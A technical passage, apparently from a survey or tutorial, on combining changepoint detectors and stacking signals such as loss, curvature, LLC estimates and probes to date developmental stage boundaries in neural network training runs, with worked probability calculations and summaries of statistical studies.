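Let a detector's hit rate be the probability that it places a boundary in a window containing a real one, and its false-alarm rate the probability that it places one in a window without any. If all $m$ detectors have the same rate $p$ and err independently, the probability that at least $k$ of them place a boundary in a window is

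$$P_k(p) = \sum_{j=k}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{m-j}.$$

For five detectors with a hit rate of 0.7, a majority finds a real boundary with probability $0.309+0.360+0.168$, or about 0.84. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.009 that a majority reports a false boundary. The last column of the table gives the expected number of false boundaries in a run of 400 checkpoints, divided into 40 windows, four of which contain real boundaries. A single detector would produce an average of 3.6 false boundaries in the other 36 windows.

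| Votes required | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False boundaries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 0.998 | 0.41 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.081 | 2.9 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.837 | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 5 (all-of) | 0.168 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

On both counts, requiring two or three votes is better than using one detector. The any-of rule suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates and has time to check each one. The all-of rule misses five out of six real boundaries here, so it makes sense only if a false boundary would cause serious problems.

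A wider tolerance window makes chance agreement much more common. A detector that scatters four boundaries at random over 400 checkpoints has a chance of about 0.1 of hitting any given window of ten checkpoints. Doubling the window raises this chance to about 0.2 and the majority vote's false-alarm rate from 0.009 to 0.058.

The benefit of a majority vote also depends on each detector having a hit rate above one half. If five detectors each find 40% of the real boundaries, a majority vote finds only 32%. Hit rates that low are plausible for training signals, since the Hessian statistics in the linear regression model missed three of the four boundaries in the LLC.

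Unequal detectors cause a similar problem. Suppose one detector has a hit rate of 0.95 and the other four have 0.5. If the strong detector finds the boundary, at least two of the weak ones must also find it, which happens with probability 11/16. If the strong one misses it, at least three weak ones must find it, with probability 5/16. The majority's hit rate is

$$0.95\times\tfrac{11}{16}+0.05\times\tfrac{5}{16}\approx 0.67,$$

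well below the 0.95 of the strong detector alone. The majority would still produce fewer false alarms, but a researcher who knew which detector was strong would not want to lose almost a third of the real boundaries.

### Weighting the votes by reliability

A weighted vote takes account of these differences. Let $h_i$ and $f_i$ be the hit and false-alarm rates of detector $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if it places a boundary in the window and 0 if it doesn't. When the detectors err independently, the evidence for a real boundary is the sum

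$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[v_i\log\frac{h_i}{f_i}+(1-v_i)\log\frac{1-h_i}{1-f_i}\right].$$

In the last example, suppose every detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The strong detector then adds 2.25 to a window's total if it places a boundary there and subtracts 2.89 if it doesn't, while each weak detector adds 1.61 or subtracts 0.59. The total is positive if the strong detector and at least one weak one place a boundary, or if at least three weak ones do without the strong one. Keeping only windows with a positive total gives a hit rate of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 0.038. Lowering the threshold to −0.2 also keeps windows where only the strong detector places a boundary, which raises the rates to 0.97 and 0.103. The weighted vote then finds slightly more real boundaries than the strong detector does by itself, with almost the same number of false alarms.

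The formula also handles signals that rarely respond well, such as the overall loss, which hides most transitions. Barez and colleagues discuss one explanation, that a network learns many small units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, but at different times because some are more common in the data than others. The sum of many small drops can then look like a smooth curve. A majority vote counts a missing boundary in the loss as a full vote against. If the loss has a hit rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the weighted vote adds 1.61 when the loss shows a boundary but subtracts only 0.09 when it doesn't.

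In a new run, nobody knows these rates. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers, which they applied to doctors who recorded conflicting information about the same patients. For stage boundaries, the method could start by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating each detector's rates against it. It would then use those rates to recalculate the probability that each window contains a real boundary, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

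This method needs more data than one training run provides. If the run has four real boundaries, each hit rate depends on about four cases, so pooling the windows from many runs would be better. The method also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent once we know whether the boundary is real. If three of five signals are near copies of each other, they will agree constantly. The method will then rate them as reliable and may rate a better, independent signal as poor.

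### Correlated errors and lagged boundaries

Signals from one run often do share errors. A change in the learning rate, for instance, can move the loss, the curvature and the LLC estimate at the same checkpoint without starting a new stage. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ all the detectors give the same result, and otherwise they err independently. The correlation between any two detectors is then $\rho$, and the majority's hit or false-alarm rate is

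$$R = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,P_k(p).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the majority's hit rate in the first example falls from 0.84 to 0.77, and its false-alarm rate rises about sixfold, from 0.009 to 0.054. Errors can be correlated in other ways, but counting similar signals as separate votes always risks making a false boundary look well supported.

Lag between signals also makes the boundary hard to date. In the two-layer language model, composition between the heads begins to rise at about step 900, previous-token attention at about 6,500, and prefix matching and in-context performance at about 8,500. If the tolerance window is wide enough to group all four, the median is step 7,500, where none of the signals has a boundary. With an odd number of boundaries, the median always coincides with one of them, but it can still mark an intermediate change that most of the signals don't measure. Reporting each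 group's range along with its median would make such cases visible.

Boundaries can be this far apart even when they come from a single signal. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tested it on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 67 categories. Their signal was the difference in log perplexity between the two kinds of sentence. Log perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. They ran two detectors on this signal. One, based on CUSUM (cumulative sums), picks the checkpoint where the means before and after differ most, and the other, from the ruptures software library, detects changes in the whole distribution of values.

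In one test of agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "this book" and "these books", CUSUM put the change at step 20,000 and ruptures put it at step 6,850. In a test of causative verbs, they put it at steps 30,000 and 8,200. Averaging each pair would give steps 13,425 and 19,100, where neither detector found a change. Manna and colleagues reported the two detectors' results separately instead of merging them.

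The CUSUM dates are probably less reliable. The formula does not correct for the lengths of the two segments, and the mean of a short segment is noisy, so the largest difference tends to fall near one end of the run. In a run of 30,800 steps, many of the dates are at step 350, at step 1,250, or between steps 28,000 and 30,000. Correcting the detector would help more here than taking a median.

### Voting by eye

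Researchers also vote informally when they declare a transition because several curves turn at about the same time. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They trained it from five random starts for 600 epochs, generated 30,000 tokens at each checkpoint, and labelled each word correct if it occurred in the training text.

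They then divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and computed the index of dispersion, $D=\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the counts. A Poisson distribution, which describes random independent events, has $D=1$. They also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the counts departed from a Poisson distribution, and tracked the vocabulary and the average length of correct words. Dispersion and KL divergence turned sharply at epochs 230 to 250. The average length rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. The training and validation losses stayed smooth.

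Hong and Hong treat these measures as independent evidence for one transition, but the measures all come from the same generated text. Some are related even more closely. The correct and incorrect words in a window must add up to 21, so one count determines the other. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, both counts have variance $21p(1-p)$, and their indices of dispersion are

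$$D_{\text{correct}}=1-p,\qquad D_{\text{incorrect}}=p.$$

As the share of correct words grows, the first index falls from near 1 and the second rises towards 1. A gradual improvement in spelling would also produce this pattern, which Hong and Hong present as the defining feature of the transition. The sharp turns and the change in word length may still mark a real reorganisation, but four or five curves that turn together should not count as separate votes.

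The timing of the signals also matches only loosely. The number of different correct words grows fastest between epochs 250 and 400, after dispersion and KL divergence have turned. Hong and Hong use epoch 350 to illustrate the transition. Without a tolerance window chosen in advance, it is hard to say what result would have counted as disagreement.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used two signals that overlap less. They wanted to choose checkpoints for a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to describe the activations of several checkpoints at once. For three language models with about a billion parameters each, they plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement and, separately, the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. They then looked for shifts in either plot.

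In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and the activations changed markedly over the same period. The two signals matched less closely in OLMo, where accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion. A rule that required both signals to change would have excluded this later change, whereas Bayazit and colleagues included the final checkpoint in their analysis. Choosing checkpoints by eye does less harm in their study than in one that tries to date a transition, because they can then use the crosscoder to test whether the features at those checkpoints differ.

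### Averaging scores before choosing boundaries

Voting discards information about how close each detector came to placing a boundary. Score-level combination keeps this information because it merges the scores before searching for boundaries.

Suppose that four detectors produce scores with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a real change raises all four scores by 2 at the same checkpoint. The average also rises by 2, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If we accept one false alarm in about 740 checkpoints, the threshold for the average is 1.5, and averaging detects the change 84% of the time. For a vote that requires at least three of the four detectors to have the same false-alarm rate, each detector's threshold must be about 1.47. Each detector then detects the change 70% of the time, and the vote detects it 66% of the time.

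Lag can reverse this advantage. If the four scores rise at four different checkpoints, the average rises by only 0.5 at each and has a 2% chance of passing the threshold there. A vote can still group the boundaries if they fall within its tolerance window. Replacing each score with its highest value within a few checkpoints gives averaging a similar tolerance, but it also raises the false-alarm rate and makes the date less precise.

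Detector scores can also be combined by taking their maximum, minimum or median instead of their mean. If every detector has the same threshold, the maximum works like a vote at each checkpoint in which one detector above the threshold is enough. The minimum works like a vote that requires all of them, and the median of an odd number of scores like one that requires a majority. With the mean, one very high score can make up for several low ones. This helps when the high score comes from the best detector, but hurts when it is an artefact, like the peak near 300 in Rahbar's ignition index.

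Scaling matters because an LLC estimate and a Hessian trace can differ by orders of magnitude. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and min-max scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. With either method, one large outlier can squeeze all the other values into a narrow range. Ranking the values avoids this but discards the distances between them.

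### Score ensembles on industrial data

The experiments on combining detector scores come from other fields. Some run several algorithms on one signal, which protects against the quirks of any one algorithm but cannot reveal a change that the signal doesn't contain. Others run one algorithm on several signals, which can cover more kinds of change but introduces lags and differences in scale. Combining loss, curvature, LLC and probes is mainly the second type. Faithfull, Rodríguez and Kuncheva (2018) used the closest design in *Combining Univariate Approaches for Ensemble Change Detection in Multivariate Data*, giving each member of an ensemble a different feature of the data to monitor.

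In *Unsupervised Offline Changepoint Detection Ensembles*, Katser, Kozitsin and colleagues (2021) tested several algorithms on the same data. They combined up to five cost functions, each based on a different simple model of a segment, such as a constant mean, a constant median or a straight line. Another cost used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between sensors. They preferred combining costs to merging finished lists of changepoints because the lists don't include information about confidence.

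The study combined four ways of scaling the costs with four ways of aggregating them, giving 16 ensembles, and tried three search methods. One search finds the best division exactly, another slides a window along the series, and the third is greedy and adds one cut at a time. The data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process (TEP), a simulated chemical plant, and the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark (SKAB), which contains sensor readings from a water-circulation rig. The score rewards detections near known changepoints and penalises misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

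| Benchmark | Search | Best single cost function | Best of 16 ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEP | Exact | 36.88 | 41.81 |
| TEP | Sliding window | 27.79 | 25.14 |
| TEP | Greedy | 36.88 | 41.81 |
| SKAB | Exact | 22.37 | 23.07 |
| SKAB | Sliding window | 18.40 | 19.38 |
| SKAB | Greedy | 24.10 | 18.10 |

Katser and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the ensemble approach is almost always preferable. The best ensemble beats the best single cost function in four of the six comparisons, but ensembles have an advantage here because there are 16 of them and only five cost functions. With exact search, only two of the 16 ensembles beat the best cost function on TEP, and only one does on SKAB. Still, the ensembles' median score is higher than that of the individual cost functions, at 34.7 versus 30.3 on TEP and 20.4 versus 19.0 on SKAB.

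The choice of ensemble also transfers badly between the benchmarks. Taking the minimum after min-max scaling gives the top score on TEP, 41.81, but only 0.18 on SKAB with the same greedy search. The Mahalanobis cost, the best single choice on TEP, scores 24.10 on SKAB, the highest of any method in the table. In this case, a single detector chosen on TEP scores far higher on SKAB than an ensemble chosen the same way.

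Such instability may arise partly because the minimum means different things for costs and detector scores. A low cost indicates a good fit, so the minimum cost is low if any one model fits the segment. A low detector score indicates no change, so the minimum score is high only if all the detectors indicate a change.

### Using disagreement between detectors

An average also hides how much the detectors disagree, which may itself change at a boundary. Stepikin, Romanenkova and Zaytsev (2025), in *WWAggr*, use this information. They train copies of a neural network to score changepoints, and at each time $t$ they collect all the copies' scores from the latest window and from the window before it. They sort the two lists and compute the Wasserstein distance,

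$$\hat W_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\right|,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest scores in the two windows and $n$ is the number of scores in each. The method places a changepoint where this distance first passes a threshold. If every copy gives a score of 0.5 in the earlier window, and then half give 0.1 and half 0.9, the mean stays at 0.5 but the distance is 0.4.

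Stepikin and colleagues compared this with simpler rules for four kinds of detector on three datasets, one of simple time series and two of surveillance video. They ranked the rules by F1 score, which balances missed changepoints against false alarms. The mean ranks, where lower is better, were:

| Rule | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| WWAggr | 1.2 |
| Median | 3.0 |
| Mean | 3.1 |
| Maximum | 3.3 |
| Single detector | 4.8 |
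| Minimum | 5.1 |

The minimum's poor result is consistent with the arithmetic of the all-of vote. Ranks do not show the size of the differences, some of which are small. For one detector on the time series, the F1 score was 0.895 with a single copy, 0.892 with the mean and 0.901 with WWAggr, and the standard deviations over three runs were around 0.03. On the road-accident videos, another detector improved from 0.319 alone to 0.407 with WWAggr, but scored 0.317 with the mean.

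The copies in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and random training order, so the single detector in the comparison is a typical copy, not the best of several different signals. When Stepikin and colleagues mixed two types of detector on the explosion videos, the results fell between those of the unmixed ensembles. For one pair, WWAggr scored 0.773 with the stronger type, 0.621 with the weaker type, and 0.684 with both. A single copy of the stronger type scored 0.695, so adding the weaker type removed all the benefit of the ensemble.

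In its present form, WWAggr would also be hard to apply to training runs. Its detectors learn from hundreds or thousands of sequences, and calibrating their scores requires examples with known changepoints. Few researchers have that many training runs with known transition times.

### Dropping weak detectors first

If weak members can cancel the benefit of combining, it makes sense to remove them first. Rayana and Akoglu (2015), in *Less is More*, developed SELECT, a method designed to do this without using a record of the true events. They tested it on networks that change over time, such as the emails sent within the energy company Enron from 1999 to 2002, where the known events included changes of chief executive and restatements of earnings. Five detection algorithms each analysed two features of the network, the weighted numbers of emails people received and sent, which gave ten lists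 of scores. The experiment therefore varied both the algorithm and the signal, although the two signals were closely related.

SELECT has two ways to choose lists. One of them, vertical selection, averages all the scores and uses the result as a provisional truth. It starts with the list that correlates best with this provisional truth, then adds another list only if doing so brings the ensemble's average closer to it.

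Horizontal selection instead uses a majority vote to choose a provisional set of events, then checks how highly each list ranks them. For one event, let $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(m)}$ be its ranks in the $m$ lists, divided by the length of the list so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the ranks were random, the probability that at least $l$ of them would be as small as $r_{(l)}$ is

$$p_{l,m}=\sum_{t=l}^{m}\binom{m}{t}r_{(l)}^{t}\left(1-r_{(l)}\right)^{m-t}.$$

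For ranks of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.8, these probabilities are about 0.05, 0.004, 0.0003, 0.19 and 0.33. The third is the lowest, so the method marks the two lists with ranks of 0.5 and 0.8 as doubtful for this event. The method repeats this for every provisional event and drops the lists with many marks.

Rayana and Akoglu measured accuracy with average precision, which is 1 if all the true events come at the top of the final ranking. On the Enron data, the best of the ten original lists scored 0.733 and the worst 0.058. They then added ten lists based on unweighted features, which were less informative on average.

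| Ensemble | 10 lists | 20 lists |
|---|---|---|
| All lists | 0.708 | 0.542 |
| Most diverse lists | 0.628 | 0.470 |
| Vertical selection | 0.713 | 0.702 |
| Horizontal selection | 0.792 | 0.780 |

Combining all ten original lists was slightly worse than using the best list alone. Horizontal selection was better than even the best list, which nobody could have identified without knowing the true events. It also scored 1.7 standard deviations above the average for random ensembles of the same size, so using fewer lists does not explain the gain. Horizontal selection had the highest score of the four ensembles in six of eight tests on several datasets.

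Choosing score lists because they differed from each other worked badly. Diversity helps when every detector is reasonably accurate, but a list of random scores also differs greatly from the others. When Rayana and Akoglu added randomly shuffled lists, the diversity-based ensemble deteriorated fastest. Being different from the other training signals is therefore not a good enough reason to include a noisy one.

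Selecting among the detectors could not remove a delay that affected all of them. One test used Twitter messages about the 2014 football World Cup, with one time point every five minutes and goals, penalties and injuries as the known events. All the ensembles had low accuracy at the exact times, and their accuracy was reasonable only with a tolerance of about half a day. Rayana and Akoglu expected the exact times to be hard to find because people post about an event after it happens.

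SELECT also evaluates each list by its agreement with the others, which is risky when the signals measure different things. In an algorithmic task, several probes might detect an intermediate result long before the loss and curvature change, and selection would keep them if they formed the majority. If only one probe detected it, that probe would look inaccurate, and both selection methods could drop it even though it was correct. Repeated measurements or an ablation can help a researcher decide whether to keep such a signal.

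## Changepoint detection on stacked signals

Signal-level combination stacks the signals into one vector series and searches it for boundaries, whereas voting and score averaging run a detector on each signal first and then combine the outputs. With stacked signals, the result depends heavily on choices the researcher makes about time, scale and noise before the search.

### Putting the signals on one grid

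Every signal needs a value at every checkpoint in the stack. LLC estimates are slow to compute, so a researcher might have the loss at 400 checkpoints but the LLC at only 40. Interpolation fills the gaps, but it turns a jump in the LLC into a ramp ten checkpoints long, and the analysis then counts each LLC measurement about ten times. Using only the 40 shared checkpoints avoids both problems but gives less precise dates for the changepoints.

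Checkpoint spacing also affects the detected boundaries, because segment costs are summed over checkpoints regardless of how many training steps separate them. Manna and colleagues saved checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, more densely early in training. With this spacing, a short early stage can carry more weight than a long late one. The search settings can also restrict where boundaries fall. In the table of sentence categories that their model ended up getting right, the boundaries from the ruptures library fall on only five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750, probably because the library by default considers only every fifth point as a possible boundary.

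Plateaus, jumps and bends also need a common form, such as each signal's slope against logarithmic time. A plateau then becomes a stretch near zero, and a turn, such as the LLC's peak at step 6,500 in the two-layer language model, becomes a drop from positive to negative values. A detector can then look for shifts in the average slope of all the signals. This works less well for sudden jumps, because the slope spikes briefly and then returns to near its earlier value.

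Slopes also amplify noise. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. Fitting a line to 11 consecutive checkpoints reduces the error in the slope to $0.095\sigma$ per checkpoint, but it blurs each boundary across the window, and adjacent slopes share 10 of their 11 values. It is often better to fit a separate sloping line to each original signal within each segment. Truong and colleagues describe the corresponding cost function as piecewise linear regression, and it can detect bends without differencing or smoothing.

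### Scaling decides which signal counts

Squared errors depend on the signals' units. During stage LM4 of the language model, the test loss fell by 0.40 and the LLC rose by 8.62. In raw units, the LLC's change counts $(8.62/0.40)^2 \approx 464$ times as much, so stacking the two would give practically the same boundaries as the LLC alone.

Z-normalisation, the usual remedy, divides each signal by its standard deviation over the whole run. That standard deviation includes the very changes the researcher wants to find. If a signal has noise $\sigma$ and jumps by $\delta$ after a fraction $q$ of the run, the height of the jump after scaling is

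$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+q(1-q)\delta^2}}.$$

Suppose two signals each jump halfway through a run, one by $10\sigma$ and the other by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each signal's noise. Z-normalisation turns these jumps into 1.96 and 1.41. Relative to noise, the squared size of the first jump is 25 times that of the second, but after z-normalisation it gets only 1.9 times as much weight. Z-normalisation also reduces the noise in the first signal to a standard deviation of about 0.2, while the noise in a signal with no jump has a standard deviation of 1. Most of the noise in the stack therefore comes from the signals that are least useful for finding the boundary.

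Wang and Samworth (2016), in *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, divide each series by an estimate of its noise standard deviation, $\sigma$. They compute the median absolute deviation of the differences between neighbouring values and multiply it by 1.05, which recovers $\sigma$ when the noise is independent and normal. A jump affects only one of the differences, so it hardly changes the estimate.

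Scaling each signal by the standard deviation of its noise works badly for a signal with almost no measurement noise. The loss on a large, fixed test set can be so smooth that its slow drift within a stage amounts to hundreds of noise standard deviations, and the loss then dominates the stack. It makes more sense to scale such a signal by its typical variation within a stage, including drift, perhaps estimated from earlier runs.

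### One objective for all the signals

Let $y_t$ be the vector of $d$ scaled signals at checkpoint $t$, in a run of $T$ checkpoints. The objective has the same form as for one signal:

$$\min_{K,\;t_1<\dots<t_K}\;\sum_{k=0}^{K} c\left(y_{t_k+1},\dots,y_{t_{k+1}}\right)+\beta K,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a segment and $\beta$ the penalty for each boundary. For shifts in the mean, the cost is $\sum_t \lVert y_t-\bar y\rVert^2$, which is simply the sum of the $d$ single-signal costs. The signals share their boundaries, but each has its own mean in every segment. Because the errors are squared, a rise in the LLC and a fall in the loss at the same checkpoint reinforce each other.

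With $d$ signals, each extra boundary adds $d$ new means and one new position to estimate, so the penalty should grow with $d$. One common choice, based on the Bayesian information criterion, is $\beta=(d+1)\log T$ once the noise has been scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For $T=400$ checkpoints, this gives a penalty of about 12 for one signal, 30 for four and 66 for ten.

The cost of a segment is still a single number, so dynamic programming and PELT find the exact minimum as before. If $F(t)$ is the lowest penalised cost up to checkpoint $t$, PELT stops considering $t$ as the last boundary once it reaches an $s$ for which

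$$F(t)+c(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s)\ge F(s).$$

The saving in computing time may be modest. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) notes that the worst-case time still grows with the square of the series length. The most important condition for linear time is that the number of changepoints grows in proportion to the length. Training runs don't meet this condition, because saving checkpoints more often lengthens the series without adding stages.

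### Choosing a segment cost

The mean-shift cost misses boundaries where only the variability of the signals or the way they move together changes. A Gaussian cost covers these cases and, apart from a constant, equals $n\log\det\hat\Sigma$ for a segment of $n$ checkpoints, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the signals in that segment. For example, it can find the boundary between a stage where the loss and a probe score move in opposite directions and one where they move independently, even if their averages stay the same. It can also place a boundary where only the noise changes, such as when the learning rate drops.

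This cost also removes the scaling problem. Multiplying a signal by $a$ adds $\log a^2$ to the total for every checkpoint, wherever the boundaries are, so the best division stays the same. However, the cost requires many estimates. With four signals, each segment has 14 parameters: four means, four variances and six covariances. In a segment of four checkpoints or fewer, the determinant is zero and the cost falls to minus infinity, so the search would select tiny segments everywhere. Two nearly identical signals cause a similar problem in longer segments. The search therefore needs a minimum segment length well above five checkpoints.

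The Mahalanobis cost needs fewer estimates because it uses one covariance matrix for the whole run. That matrix mixes the noise with the differences between stages, as z-normalisation does.

Truong and colleagues also describe a cost that replaces every value with its rank within its own signal. Ranks limit the effect of outliers, and the result is the same for the loss and its logarithm. But ranks are a poor choice for a signal that falls throughout training. Without noise, the ranks of such a signal form a straight line from highest to lowest, whatever the shape of the curve, so all information about timing is lost.

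Kernel costs can respond to any change in the distribution of the vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the cost of a segment of $n$ checkpoints is

$$n-\frac1n\sum_{s,t}\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert y_s-y_t\rVert^2\right).$$

Each term in the sum is near 1 for similar checkpoints and near 0 for very different ones. An outlier among otherwise identical checkpoints adds at most $2-2/n$ to the cost, whereas its effect on the mean-shift cost has no limit. This bound would help with artefacts like the peak in Rahbar's ignition index. The researcher has to choose $\gamma$, which determines how far apart two checkpoints must be to count as different, and the distances still depend on the scaling of the signals.

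Matteson and James (2013), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Multiple Change Point Analysis of Multivariate Data*, use the energy distance, which compares the distances between two segments with those inside each. If $X$ and $Y$ are random vectors from the two segments and $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of them, it is

$$\mathcal E(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert^{\alpha}-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert^{\alpha}-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2.$$

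The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For example, suppose a signal is always 0 before a boundary and is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability after it. The mean doesn't change, but with $\alpha=1$ the energy distance is $2-0-1=1$. At $\alpha=2$ the formula would measure only the difference in means, so the range of $\alpha$ excludes 2.

Matteson and James's method, E-Divisive, adds one boundary at a time, where the energy distance between the segments on either side, weighted for their lengths, is largest. The segment after a proposed boundary may end at any later checkpoint. If it always ran to the last checkpoint, a signal that rose and later returned could make the mixture of values after the boundary look like the values before it. To test a new boundary, Matteson and James shuffle the observations within each existing segment and repeat the search 499 times,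 reshuffling each time. They keep the boundary if fewer than 5% of the shuffled series produce as large a distance.

The test relies on shuffling partly because there is little theory on how large a distance to expect by chance. According to *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data* (2026), statisticians have paid relatively little attention to the large-sample behaviour of such scans. The method also loses its generality with very many signals, such as separate probes for every layer and feature, because in high dimensions the energy distance mostly reflects differences in the means and total variance (Cai, Xu and Zhou, *Distributional change point analysis*, 2026).

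### What a shared boundary gains

The strongest argument for stacking comes from economics, where a panel is a set of series that cover the same period, such as the growth rates of many countries. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, assumes that all $N$ series change at one unknown time, though the size and direction of the change may differ between series. He estimates this time by minimising the total squared error, which is the mean-shift objective with one boundary.

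When the change date is estimated from a single series, a longer record doesn't eliminate the error, because the extra data don't reduce the noise near the change. As the number of series $N$ grows, the probability of finding the exact date approaches 1, even if only one observation follows the change. This result allows some series not to change, provided that the sum of the squared jumps across all series grows faster than $\sqrt N$.

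Bai simulated series of ten observations with noise of standard deviation 1 and jumps drawn uniformly between $-2$ and 2. With one series, the noise was too large to date the change reliably, but with 100, the estimated date was correct every time. He advises against dating each series separately and averaging the dates, because a series without a change can return any date.

A training run rarely provides close to 100 suitable signals, and the noise in them is not independent. Bai's result still holds when the series are weakly correlated. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports later work by Kim showing that dependence across series and over time changes how quickly the estimate becomes precise.

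### How flat signals dilute the evidence

Summed evidence grows with every signal that jumps, but the threshold grows with every signal in the stack. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a test at one fixed checkpoint $t$. For a single signal without a change, the reduction in squared error from a cut at $t$, divided by the noise variance, has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A jump of $\delta$ at $t$ gives this distribution a noncentrality of

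$$\lambda=\frac{t(T-t)}{T}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2},$$

which measures the strength of the evidence. A jump a quarter of the way through 400 checkpoints has $\lambda=9$ if its height is $0.35\sigma$. When $d$ signals have independent noise, their sum has $d$ degrees of freedom and a noncentrality equal to the total of the individual values.

At the 5% level, the threshold for one signal is 3.84, and a jump with $\lambda=9$ passes it with probability $\Phi(3-1.96)\approx0.85$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If we add nine flat signals, the threshold rises to 18.31 and the probability of detection falls to

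$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-4.5}\,4.5^{\,j}}{j!}\;P\left(\chi^2_{10+2j}>18.31\right)\approx0.49.$$

The table compares this with the opposite case, in which every signal has a faint jump with $\lambda=2$.

| Signals in the stack | Threshold | Detection if one signal jumps ($\lambda=9$) | Detection if all jump ($\lambda=2$ each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
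| 4 | 9.49 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 18.31 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

If all ten signals jump with noncentrality $\lambda=9$, the total is 90 and detection is practically certain. For a given number of signals, the detection probability depends only on the total noncentrality. With ten signals, a total of 9 gives a probability of 0.49, whether it comes from one signal or is spread evenly over all ten. In the even case, testing any one signal alone would detect the change with a probability of only 0.16.

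A real search tests many checkpoints and needs higher thresholds, but the same trade-off applies. Adding three probes for unrelated features to a signal that already shows a transition well makes the transition harder to find, while adding three signals that each respond slightly to the transition makes it easier to find. Researchers looking for unknown stages can't tell in advance which effect the added signals will have.

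### When only a few signals change

Flat signals reduce the chance of detection less when the test uses the largest of the individual statistics instead of their sum, with a threshold that allows for ten chances of a false alarm. If only one of ten signals jumps, with $\lambda=9$, the largest statistic passes its threshold with probability 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the sum. If all ten jump, each with $\lambda=2$, the sum does better, with probability 0.89 compared with 0.58 for the largest statistic.

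Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Multiple-change-point detection for high-dimensional time series via Sparsified Binary Segmentation*, compute a CUSUM statistic for each series that corrects for the lengths of the segments before and after each time. They then add up only the statistics that exceed a threshold, as a compromise between averaging them all and taking the maximum. Two examples with 100 series of 1,024 points show why neither alternative is always enough.

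In the first example, only one of 100 series changes, halfway through. The average of the 100 statistics peaks far from the true change, but the maximum and the thresholded sum both find it. In the second example, 50 series change at time 100 and are highly autocorrelated afterwards, which produces large statistics at many wrong times. Here the maximum fails, but the average and the thresholded sum find the change.

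However, the threshold reintroduces a weakness of voting. If a change is too faint to pass the threshold in any one series, the sum is zero, even if all 100 series changed together. The thresholded sum therefore works better for clear changes in a few signals than for faint changes in many.

Wang and Samworth look for the weighted combination of series in which the jump stands out most, then search that single combined series instead of thresholding each series separately. The ideal weights are proportional to the jumps in the individual series, but those are unknown, so the method estimates the weights from the matrix of CUSUM statistics for all series and times. It favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

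One set of simulations used 500 series of 2,000 points, with a change at time 800. The overall size of the change stayed constant while the number of series sharing it varied. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated time of the change, measured in time points.

| Method | 3 series change | All 500 change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| Sum of squared statistics | 22.6 | 25.1 |
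| Largest statistic | 15.5 | 71.8 |
| Thresholded sum | 159.7 | 86.1 |

The sum performs almost equally well in both cases, as expected from the noncentrality calculation. The largest statistic becomes much less accurate as the change spreads. The thresholded sum does badly in both cases, perhaps because Cho and Fryzlewicz designed it for changes in variance and correlation, whereas these simulations changed the means.

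With the ideal weights, the error would be 7.8 in both columns. Ideal weights also eliminate dilution, because the combined series has only one degree of freedom. In the earlier example, a jump with $\lambda=9$ would keep its detection probability of 0.85 however many flat signals the stack contained. This suggests estimating the weights on earlier runs of the same network and fixing them before analysing a new run. The weights would help only with transitions like those in the earlier runs.

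### Two signals that change at different times

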